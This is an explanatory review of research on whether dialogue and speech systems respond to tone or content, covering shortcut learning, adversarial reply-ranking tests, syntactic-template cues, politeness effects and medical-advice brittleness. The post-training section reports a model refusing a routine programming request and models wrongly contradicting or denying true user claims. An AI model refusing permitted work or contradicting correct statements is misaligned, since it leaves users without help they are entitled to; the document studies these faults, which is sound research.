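# Do dialogue systems respond to tone or to content? The evidence and the tests for shortcut reliance

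## What counts as a surface feature, and when reliance on it is a shortcut

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, through text, speech or both. Examples include customer-service chatbots, telephone booking lines and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. When a user speaks, the system's response could depend on the words or on how the user says them. The two usually agree, but they conflict when, for example, a caller says "everything is fine" while crying. Much of the research on tone and content consists of constructing such cases and counting the systems' responses.

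Content is what a person says, as a faithful transcript would preserve it, and delivery is how they say it: the pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and voice quality. (Linguists use the word prosody for pitch, loudness, timing and pausing.) A surface feature is a property of an input's form that can vary while the content stays fixed. Delivery is one, but writing has surface features too. "Close the account" and "Could you close the account, please?" make the same request, but the second is more polite. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews several surface features that language models rely on, including writing style, word overlap between two passages, and the presence of words such as "not" and "never". Negation carries meaning, but it becomes a surface cue when a model treats the presence of "not" as a sign of a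 particular answer, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

"Surface feature" is a neutral term. A sob, for example, is part of an utterance's form but may be the most important thing about the utterance.

### How dialogue systems arrive at a response

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked on surface features by design. It searched a typed sentence for its highest-ranked keyword and applied a pattern rule attached to that word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) gives the example "I know everybody laughed at me". "Everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA returns "Who in particular are you thinking of?" without representing laughter or people.

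Later systems draw on large collections of human conversation. Some rank a fixed list of candidate replies and return the best match, while others generate a reply word by word. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021), a primer on multilingual dialogue systems, described stored replies as fluent but noted that a fixed list limits what a system can say. It found that the generated replies of the time were often vague or incoherent. Large language models have mostly fixed that problem, and current assistants generate their replies. The difference still affects how systems are tested. With a fixed list, the experimenter can see which candidate the system picked. Generated replies vary in wording from one run to the next, so the experimenter has to sort them into categories, such as "sends help" and "does not send help", and compare rates.

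A spoken dialogue system can be cascaded or audio-native. A cascaded system runs three programs in series: a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text language model generates a response based on the transcript, and a synthesiser turns the response into sound. An audio-native model is a language model that receives the speech itself. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which an encoder converts the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, and an adapter shortens that sequence and maps it into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then generates its output from the adapted speech and any written instructions.

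A cascade cannot use tone that its transcript omits. Suppose one caller says "everything is fine" calmly, another says it in tears, and the recogniser returns the same three words for both. The text model then receives identical input, so any difference between its responses is due to chance. A better text model would not help, because the recogniser has already removed the tone.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the point in terms of information theory. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to the task. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(T;Y) does the same for the transcript. Billa defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

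ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y).

A system that works from the transcript alone, such as a cascade, cannot recover information that only the audio carries. Almost nothing is lost when sorting news stories by topic, because the transcript is enough, but the loss can be large when detecting sarcasm.

Measurements are consistent with this argument. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether voice systems act on audible cues. One system was a cascade that passes only the transcribed words to a text model. The audio changed its actions by +0.01, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.05. Passing the same transcripts to two other text models gave +0.02 and +0.03.

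The limit depends on what the transcript leaves out. Sobbing can garble a word and so leave a trace in the text, and a developer can add a program that labels the caller's emotion and passes the label along. Most cascades have no such program. *X-Talk* (2025) describes the majority as a rigid sequence of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis. Developers still choose that sequence for reasons unrelated to tone. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends it for support and approval work, where a business may want to store the transcript and run policy checks before replying to the caller.

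Some current products combine the two designs. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, takes in and produces speech in a single model but can hand harder reasoning to a separate text model, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains. In one of its two modes, the developer's application prepares the hand-off. The event that triggers the hand-off contains no record of what the user said, and OpenAI tells developers to reconstruct the request from transcripts. A sob could therefore change how the voice model speaks without affecting the text model that decides what to do, unless the application passes on a note about it. So even in an audio-native product, some decisions may be made without access to the audio.

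### How training data produces a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual data because a cue happens to accompany the right answer, and fails when the cue no longer does. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it learned location instead of shape, it does no better than random guessing when location no longer goes with shape.

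A rule based on shape fits the training pictures perfectly, but so do a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also pass a test set with the same arrangement, so only pictures that break the link between the cue and the label can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about photographs. If the cows in a training set mostly stand on grass, detecting grass is a successful way to find cows in similar photographs, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

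Text can contain shortcuts too. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) deliberately built one in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They took short texts labelled with one of four emotions and had a language model rewrite each in a formal or a casual style. The chance of a formal rewrite was 0% for neutral texts, 33% for amusement, 67% for joy and 100% for excitement. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the label. BERT reached 89.1% accuracy on new texts with the same link between style and emotion. Its accuracy was only 30.2% on texts with the link reversed, where the task was the same but formality pointed to the wrong label. The same procedure on restaurant and business reviews with star ratings produced a smaller drop, from 60.8% to 41.5%.

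In speech, wording can be a cue that accompanies tone. Angry people tend to use angry words, and Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that models using only the words can match or beat acoustic models at identifying a speaker's emotion. A model trained on such recordings can reduce its error substantially without using the voice.

Training can also make a model lose information about tone of voice. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) examined an audio embedding, a model that turns recordings into vectors for other programs to use. Adding training speech labelled only for its words raised the model's accuracy at spotting keywords by 76 percentage points and lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion by 14 points, to 21.1%. Emotion accuracy probably fell because the word-labelled data didn't require prosody, not because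 the model lacked the capacity for both tasks. Brief further training on a far smaller collection, in which actors speak a fixed set of sentences with different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered keyword accuracy by only five points.

### An invented example: two wordings, two deliveries

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. A telephone line for people who live alone uses a voice system that can escalate a call to a human responder. The testers record two sentences, "everything is fine" and "please send help", each in a calm voice and in a crying voice, and play each of the four recordings to the system many times. It escalates at these rates:

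| | Calm | Crying |
|---|---|---|
| "Everything is fine" | 5% | 45% |
| "Please send help" | 85% | 95% |

The wording effect is the change in escalation when the words change and the delivery stays the same, averaged over the two deliveries. It is 85 − 5 = 80 points in the calm voice and 95 − 45 = 50 points in the crying voice, an average of 65. The delivery effect is the change from calm to crying with the same words, averaged over the two wordings. Crying adds 45 − 5 = 40 points to "everything is fine" and 95 − 85 = 10 points to "please send help", an average of 25. The system therefore depends on both the words and the delivery, but more on the words.

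The interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 10 − 40 = −30 points, so crying matters less when the words already ask for help. Part of that could be a ceiling effect, since a rate of 85% can rise by at most 15 points. One way to check is to compare odds. Crying multiplies the odds of escalation by about 15.5 when the words are reassuring and by about 3.4 when they ask for help, so the interaction in this example is not just a result of using percentages.

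Idealised systems would produce the following results, with all figures in percentages or percentage points:

| System | Fine, calm | Fine, crying | Help, calm | Help, crying | Wording effect | Delivery effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely word-driven | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Purely tone-driven | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Integrating: either sign is enough | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
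| Integrating: each sign adds half | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An interaction of zero doesn't prove that a system ignores one of the cues, because a system that simply adds their effects also has an interaction of zero. Average effects can mislead too. Suppose a system escalates only when words and voice disagree, much as a sarcasm detector might look for praise in a flat tone. Its average wording and delivery effects are both zero, although it needs both cues to work. Only the interaction, at −200, shows this, so a careful experimenter reports all four cells.

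Whether any of these systems takes a shortcut depends on what it ought to do. Suppose the operators of the line want escalation whenever either the words or the voice signals distress, and that in ordinary traffic the two nearly always agree. Of 1,000 calls, 480 are calm and reassuring, 480 are tearful requests for help, 20 are from callers who cry but say they are fine, and 20 are calm requests for help. The word-driven system mishandles only the tearful callers who say they are fine, and the tone-driven system only the calm requests for help. Both would score 98% on a benchmark made from ordinary calls, so their scores would not show which one relies on words and which on tone. On a test with equal numbers of the four kinds of call, each system gets one kind entirely wrong and scores 75%. The system with the made-up rates averages 80% on that test, only five points better than a program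 with no access to the voice.

Billa's acoustic surplus gives the same result in bits. If the mixed calls never occurred, the transcript would always determine the right answer and the surplus would be zero. In the balanced test the audio still determines the answer, but in the half of the calls where the words are "everything is fine", the transcript leaves two equally likely answers. The audio therefore provides 0.81 bits of information about the right answer and the transcript 0.31, so the surplus is 0.5 bits. This difference comes entirely from the mixture of calls, since the sentences and the operators' policy are the same in both cases.

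### When following the words is the shortcut

If the voice carries the decisive information, as it can with the caller in tears, a rule that uses only the words is a shortcut, because it works on ordinary calls and fails on unusual ones. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports something similar in audio-native models, whose answers clustered on "neutral" when the words were emotionally neutral, even where the speaker's voice conveyed a clear emotion. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "excessive invariance" for a model's failure to react to a difference that matters.

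It is harder to say how often the voice matters outside such constructed cases. When *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual test built on natural recordings, replaced the audio with transcripts, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, fell by an average of 8.69 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the loss of prosody and other cues in the voice. A transcript can also omit background sounds and the speaker's identity, so the figure is better read as the value of everything in the audio beyond the words, not just tone.

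Data cannot establish which rule is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule lies "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that they seldom rely on the statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link. Researchers more often ask whether a cue is relevant to the task, whether it holds up on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether relying on it does harm. These standards can conflict. A human operator would react to crying, but a system that relies on crying may neglect people who stay calm in an emergency. Anyone who claims that a system relies on a shortcut therefore needs to state what the system is for, and whether tone is legitimate evidence is in dispute.

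Some researchers hold that dialogue systems match words and sentence patterns with little regard for meaning. Others point to answers that change with politeness or emotional tone even when the question stays the same. Studies of speech models often find the opposite fault, in which the model responds to the words but ignores the voice. If a system's answer stays the same when the tone changes, one side can count that as robustness and the other as a defect. It may also be unclear whether the system failed to detect the tone or detected it and gave it no weight.

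## The case that written dialogue systems match words and sentence patterns

Some of the clearest evidence that dialogue systems match words comes from response selection, the task of picking a reply from a fixed list, as older chatbots did. A program called a ranker scores how well each candidate reply fits the conversation so far, known as the context.

Developers train a ranker on right and wrong replies. The right reply is the line a person wrote next. Developers usually drew the wrong ones at random from other conversations, which is easy, but a random line is almost always about something else. If the context is about a hotel stay, the real reply probably mentions the room or the staff, while the random line might be about a football match. Similarity to the context therefore goes with the right answer throughout the training data, much as position went with shape in the pictures of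 stars and moons. A ranker can do well by measuring similarity, without checking whether the reply answers the question or contradicts an earlier line.

### Wrong replies that share the context's words

In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested rankers on wrong replies that resemble the context. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that doing 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and the other speaker says that's impossible. "Start your timer, here we go" is a valid reply, although it shares no content word with the conversation. "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" is a wrong reply that repeats a phrase from the conversation and adds "gym", a word associated with push-ups. A ranker that measures overlap scores the question about cake higher. To reject it, the ranker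 would have to detect that "piece of cake" meant "easy" and that the speaker has just been challenged to prove the boast.

Annotators wrote five such adversarial replies for each of 11,429 contexts, and other annotators removed or rewrote any that could pass as valid. The resulting dataset, DailyDialog++, also has five valid replies for each context. Sai and colleagues then built a ranker called DEB by training BERT on 727 million pairs of contexts and replies from Reddit, then on DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies. DEB separated valid replies from random ones with 88.29% accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.75% when the wrong replies were adversarial, where guessing would give 50%, and it rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial replies.

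Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, built a test that doesn't require anyone to write new replies. They took conversations about fixing problems with the Ubuntu operating system, each with one right reply and nine wrong ones, and replaced one wrong reply with a line copied from the conversation. A ranker based on BERT put the right reply first in 82.0% of the original tests and 19.9% of the altered ones. Since only one candidate had changed, the copied line must have outscored the right reply in every conversation that the ranker got wrong only after the change. Performance on the altered test also tended to fall as ordinary training continued, so more of this training seems to have strengthened the shortcut.

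A copied line is an extreme case of overlap that a working chatbot could filter out, but other errors are harder to filter. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, examined the output of dialogue systems and found seven kinds of error that can occur in replies on the right topic. In one, the reply belongs to the wrong speaker, as when a job applicant who is asked what salary they expect promises to pay extra for overtime. In another, the time is wrong, such as when a question about next Monday gets an answer about yesterday.

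### How far harder training helped

If models learn the shortcut from random wrong replies, training them on harder ones should weaken it. Writing harder ones by hand is slow and expensive, so Gupta and colleagues generated them in two ways. The first method blanks out parts of a real line and has a language model fill the gaps to suit an unrelated conversation. For example, a question about a hotel stay gets a reply about enjoying "the marriage". The second method takes keywords from the real context and has the model use them in a reply to some other conversation. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) instead showed GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, some human-written replies from DailyDialog++ and asked it for more.

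Whang and colleagues kept the randomly chosen wrong replies and added three tasks on the order of lines in a conversation. The ranker had to find where a missing line belonged, spot a line from another conversation, and pick out from a shuffled set the line that came just before the last one.

The table gives results for one ranker from each study, as percentages. The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

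| Ranker | Measure | Ordinary training, random wrong replies in the test | Ordinary training, hard wrong replies in the test | Harder training, hard wrong replies in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEB, Sai and colleagues | Accuracy | 88.29 | 66.75 | 92.65 |
| BERT, Gupta and colleagues | Accuracy | 89.34 | 77.82 | 87.45 |
| BERT, Lee and colleagues | Right reply first of six | 86.5 | 67.4 | 93.7 |
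| BERT, Whang and colleagues | Right reply first of ten | 82.0 | 19.9 | 31.0 |

The first three rows show large gains from few examples. Adding adversarial replies for just 100 contexts to the training data raised the share of such replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. Lee and colleagues found that the ranker did about as well when GPT-3 drew on only nine human-written examples as when it drew on the full pool of 9,259. The same models did much better with different training data, so the original weakness came mostly from the data.

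Some of the gain may come from a new shortcut. The adversarial replies in DailyDialog++ average 13.8 words and the valid ones 10.1, so a ranker trained on them could learn to reject long replies. Consistent with this, a ranker that Sai and colleagues trained using only adversarial replies as wrong examples scored 90.49% against adversarial replies but 63.99% against random ones, which should be easier to reject. Random replies are ordinary lines from other conversations, so their length would not mark them as wrong. Testing the ranker without the context would show how much such cues contribute.

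Training on one kind of trap also transfers only partly to another. Lee and colleagues tested their method on a second dataset, PersonaChat, where the trap was a copied line. The right reply ranked first in 68.4% of these tests, up from 31.6%, but with random wrong replies the share fell from 81.5% to 77.4%. Gupta and colleagues compared the rankers' scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from dialogue systems. The correlation was 0.30 after training on random wrong replies, 0.35 with human-written adversarial ones and 0.38 with the keyword method. All three correlations are weak, so the scores still left out most of what made a reply good or bad to human raters.

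Large language models reject misleading overlap much better, even without special training. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SLIDE*, asked several models to judge replies from DailyDialog++:

| Model | Adversarial replies rejected | Valid replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.01% | 59.36% |
| GPT-4 | 97.40% | 80.43% |
| Small model trained on the dataset | 90.28% | 91.83% |

A model that rejects replies too readily will reject most adversarial ones whether or not it understands them, and GPT-3.5's low acceptance rate for valid replies suggests that it was somewhat too strict. GPT-4 was better at both accepting valid replies and rejecting adversarial ones, which a change in strictness alone cannot explain. It still rejected about one valid reply in five, and the small trained model had the best overall accuracy. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern,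 in which large models recognise bad replies well but have trouble when many different replies would be acceptable.

Early models had other weaknesses as judges of dialogue besides their reliance on word overlap. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models could detect deliberate damage to a reply, and none detected every kind. ChatGPT detected an inserted contradiction in 10.2% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 52.9%. Both models are several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

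### Scrambling the conversation

Experimenters can test systems that generate replies by damaging the context and seeing whether the reply changes, since these systems have no candidate list to alter. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues damaged the context in ten ways, including reordering or dropping lines, shuffling the words within each line, and deleting every noun or every verb. They trained three types of small model on intact conversations and damaged the context only at test time. In one example, a customer asks where to find Chinese-style clothing and says she wants a silk coat, and the shop assistant shows her some. The model continues with "How much is it?" and gives the same reply when the words within every line are shuffled.

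Sankar and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the reply a person actually gave. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. On everyday conversations, their transformer (the type of network behind current language models) had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words in every line raised it by only 0.15, while deleting all the nouns raised it by 2.60. The model apparently used which words occurred but made almost no use of their order.

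The model may still have used meaning. Someone who read the shopping conversation with its words scrambled could still tell that it was about buying a coat, and "How much is it?" would be a sensible guess for the reply. Word order matters for working out who owes money to whom, but many everyday replies do not depend on it. Perplexity also averages over all the words in all the replies, so it can hide a few replies where word order was decisive.

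In a simulated restaurant-booking task, shuffling the lines of the conversation raised the perplexity of an LSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence) by 41.21, from 1.06. The transformer's perplexity rose by only 0.38, from 1.07. The transformer still predicted the replies almost perfectly after the shuffle, so the order of the lines can't have been very important to the task. The LSTM may have done badly because its training included no scrambled conversations. This weakens the usual interpretation, that the LSTM used the conversation's structure and the transformer neglected it. How much a model's predictions worsen when its input is damaged is therefore weak evidence of whether it understands the conversation.

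The same models did use the history when the task depended on it. In a game where two speakers work out which friend they have in common, giving an LSTM only the last line raised its perplexity from 10.60 to 42.73.

A model's insensitivity to damaged text is easier to interpret when the damage should change its answer. Sai and colleagues tested DEB, a model that judges whether replies are acceptable, by jumbling the words of valid replies, which made them ungrammatical and therefore unacceptable. DEB accepted 87.9% of the intact replies, but it also accepted 69.3% of the jumbled ones, which it clearly should have rejected. However, DEB, like the models that Sankar and colleagues tested, is tiny by current standards.

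### Sentence patterns that signal a subject

Arguments about newer models have moved from shared words to sentence structure, which, like politeness and dialect, is a feature of form that might affect a reply. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They also sorted questions into subject areas, or domains, such as geography and cookery. A template t can act as a shortcut to a domain d when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole (P(t | d) is much greater than P(t)). A model might then infer the subject from the sentence pattern and answer accordingly, whatever the words mean.

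To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples made from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own template, so a place and its country always appeared in one sentence pattern, and a creative work and its genre in another. They kept the wording deliberately vague, describing a place and its country only as having "a fundamental association".

The models then had to complete facts in five settings. Each setting had an in-domain version, which used the template for that type of fact, and a cross-domain version, which used a template from another type. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion parameters. The example questions are simpler than the sentences in the experiment.

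| Setting | Example | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: the training wording | "Where is Paris located?" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym: same pattern, similar words | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym: same pattern, opposite meaning | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent: same pattern, random words | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
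| Paraphrase: same meaning, new pattern | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym row is the best evidence for the shortcut, because reversing the meaning of the sentence made no difference to accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 37 points with the cross-domain templates, which should not have happened if the model had only memorised that Paris goes with France and ignored the rest of the sentence.

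In the disfluent row, however, where the prompts were random words, in-domain accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.24 for the three model sizes, so a familiar sequence of parts of speech was rarely enough to produce the answer. Shaib and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were uncommon in this experiment.

Larger models were no less dependent on the template. Switching to a cross-domain template in the exact setting lowered scores by 51 points at 1 billion parameters, 41 at 7 billion and 54 at 13 billion. In-domain accuracy on paraphrases did improve with size, from 0.53 to 0.84.

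The vague wording limits what the experiment can show, because apart from the name itself, the template was almost the only sign of which fact the sentence was about. If a sentence in the genre template states only that Paris has a relationship with something, "France" is not obviously the right completion. The models clearly can learn to treat a sentence pattern as a sign of the subject, but the experiment doesn't show how much they do so after ordinary training, where a word like "located" gives the same information.

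Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2 and GPT-4o with FlanV2, a public collection of instructions that formed part of OLMo-2's training data. One of its tasks is to decide whether a tweet is positive or negative. When synonyms replaced words in the instructions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But in this test they classed a template as in-domain for a given item if the model had answered that item correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. Some of the gap comes from this sorting, because a model that fails an item in one wording will often fail it again when a few words change, whatever the cause. They did not test reasoning models, and they call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on FlanV2.

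### Cues from post-training in recent models

Developers turn a general language model into an assistant through post-training, which uses many separate datasets to teach skills such as coding, refusing dangerous requests and correcting false claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each dataset also contains incidental patterns of style, which the model learns to treat as cues for using the skill. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

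Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search that combines prompt features, scores the model's responses for a chosen fault and then concentrates on the features that produced the worst responses. The rates therefore describe the prompts the search selected, not ordinary use. When the search targeted responses that wrongly contradicted the user, 52% of the final prompts produced the fault in Haiku, 39% in Sonnet and 9% in Opus, which suggests that larger models do better. But when it targeted responses that stuck to the task and ignored the user's distress or other needs, the rates were 12% for Haiku, 91% for Sonnet and 39% for Opus. Most of the faults persisted when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts, so they did not depend on exact wording.

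Developers usually keep their training data secret, so the cause of such errors is hard to establish. The training data for Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, is public. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues also reformatted 1,500 reasoning questions to match another part of the training data, where answers were usually short. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, changed little. The questions were no harder than before, so Tülu 3's training is the likely cause.

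Murray and colleagues then changed the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the right response is to deny the claim. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventors, the false denials became less common. The new versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. As with the rankers, the shortcut weakened once the training data included cases where the cue was present but the answer it usually signaled was wrong.

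Removing one cue can leave others in place. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similar questions about cause and effect that have opposite answers, so a model that copies the answer from a similar training question will be wrong. The paper reports that language models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, so it adds a second version that rewrites the questions as statements for the model to judge true or false.

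## The case that tone and manner change the answer

Researchers have tested dialogue systems by making the same request politely or rudely, in a standard or regional dialect, and in a flat or excited voice. They have often found that the response changes, though how much depends heavily on the model and the task. The best-known claim, that language models answer more accurately when the user is rude, did not hold up when researchers repeated the test. Effects in small models, in medical advice and in speech are harder to dismiss.

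### Politeness and rudeness in typed questions

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science, then varied the tone by adding prefixes. One very polite prefix was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude prefix was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral questions had no prefix. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the very polite questions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, and its accuracy rose with each step from very polite to very rude.

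With 50 questions, a four-point difference is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each version ten times and found that the averages differed by more than the variation between runs would explain. This suggests that GPT-4o reliably did better on those 50 questions when the prefix was rude. The result is only weak evidence about other questions, because every run used the same 50.

The advantage disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) gave the 50 questions to GPT-4o again in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone*. The model scored 82.2% with very polite prefixes, 80.4% with no prefix and 82.6% with very rude ones.

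In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from different companies on 1,446 exam questions in six subjects, using prefixes from the original study. They compared three pairs of tones for each model and subject, for a total of 54 comparisons. Four were statistically significant, and the largest difference was 3.22 points. They didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 54 would be significant by chance even if tone had no effect. The direction of the differences is a little more informative. The models did better with the neutral or polite version in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved the very rude prefix, and worse in only five. Rudeness may have lowered these models' scores by about a point, and there is no sign that it helped.

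Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" improved performance by 115% in relative terms. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, pointed out that this figure relied on picking the most effective appeal. When they averaged the original results over all the appeals and benchmarks, the improvement was 2.58%. In their own test, the average gain was 1%, which was not significant.

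| Study | Questions | Models | Change in wording | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | 50 | GPT-4o | Very polite to very rude | +4.0 points |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026 | 50 | GPT-4o | Very polite to very rude | +0.4 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,446 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Neutral to very rude | −3.2 to +0.7 points, depending on model and subject |
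| Vaugrante and colleagues | 750 | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | Emotional appeal added | +1% on average, not significant |

Dobariya and Kumar found larger effects when they extended their 2026 study to 570 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and added two extreme tones. In the new prefixes, the user either flattered the model by saying it was never wrong or threatened to destroy it if it failed. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the seven tones.

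| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

The ten-point drop when users flattered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is unlikely to be chance. That model gave effectively the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested the difference across questions and found it highly significant. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% on the 50 easier questions in every tone, so a ceiling effect hid its sensitivity to tone. On the harder set, a threat lowered its score by 11 points.

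Tone seems to have almost no effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), the model averaged 88.63% on 570 questions with flattering prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones. The two models most sensitive to tone are small, inexpensive versions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is also built for low cost, and its accuracy varied by only 1.3 points.

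It isn't clear that tone caused the drops. The flattering and threatening prefixes are several sentences long and add content as well as changing the manner of the request. A prefix of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, would show how much of the drops comes from any distracting text. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between quick and careful modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative.

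### Wording in messages to a medical adviser

A model that knows the one right answer to an exam question may give it whatever the tone, but requests for advice leave more room for manner to have an effect. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took patients' questions from 61 invented cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts, and altered each in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. Some changes were trivial, such as typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters. A "colourful" version added exclamations and words like "wow" and "really", and an "uncertain" version added hedges like "maybe" and "sort of". Four models, including GPT-4, then advised the patients.

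The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. A model's advice can change between runs even when the message stays the same, so they also ran each original message again and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed. The table shows how much more often recommendations changed after rewording, in percentage points.

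| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three recommendations. But extra spaces, which express no emotion, changed the advice on home care about half as often as colourful language did. Part of the effect of colourful language therefore probably comes from a general sensitivity to edits.

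Another part could be a response to content. A patient who is "really tired" has reported a worse symptom than one who is "tired", and a patient who "maybe" had chest pain has given weaker evidence of it. But if the models had treated the colourful messages as descriptions of more serious illness, they should have recommended more care. Instead, changes toward less care rose by 6.5 points on the question of managing at home. In cases where clinicians' answers were available for comparison, wrong recommendations to stay at home rose by 5.9 points. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as brittleness and do not claim that a given style reliably pushes advice in one direction.

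Human advisers may also react to style. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave similar messages to 36 medical students and four models, and concluded that style affected the models more. They measured how stable the answers were by the mutual information between answers to the original and reworded messages.

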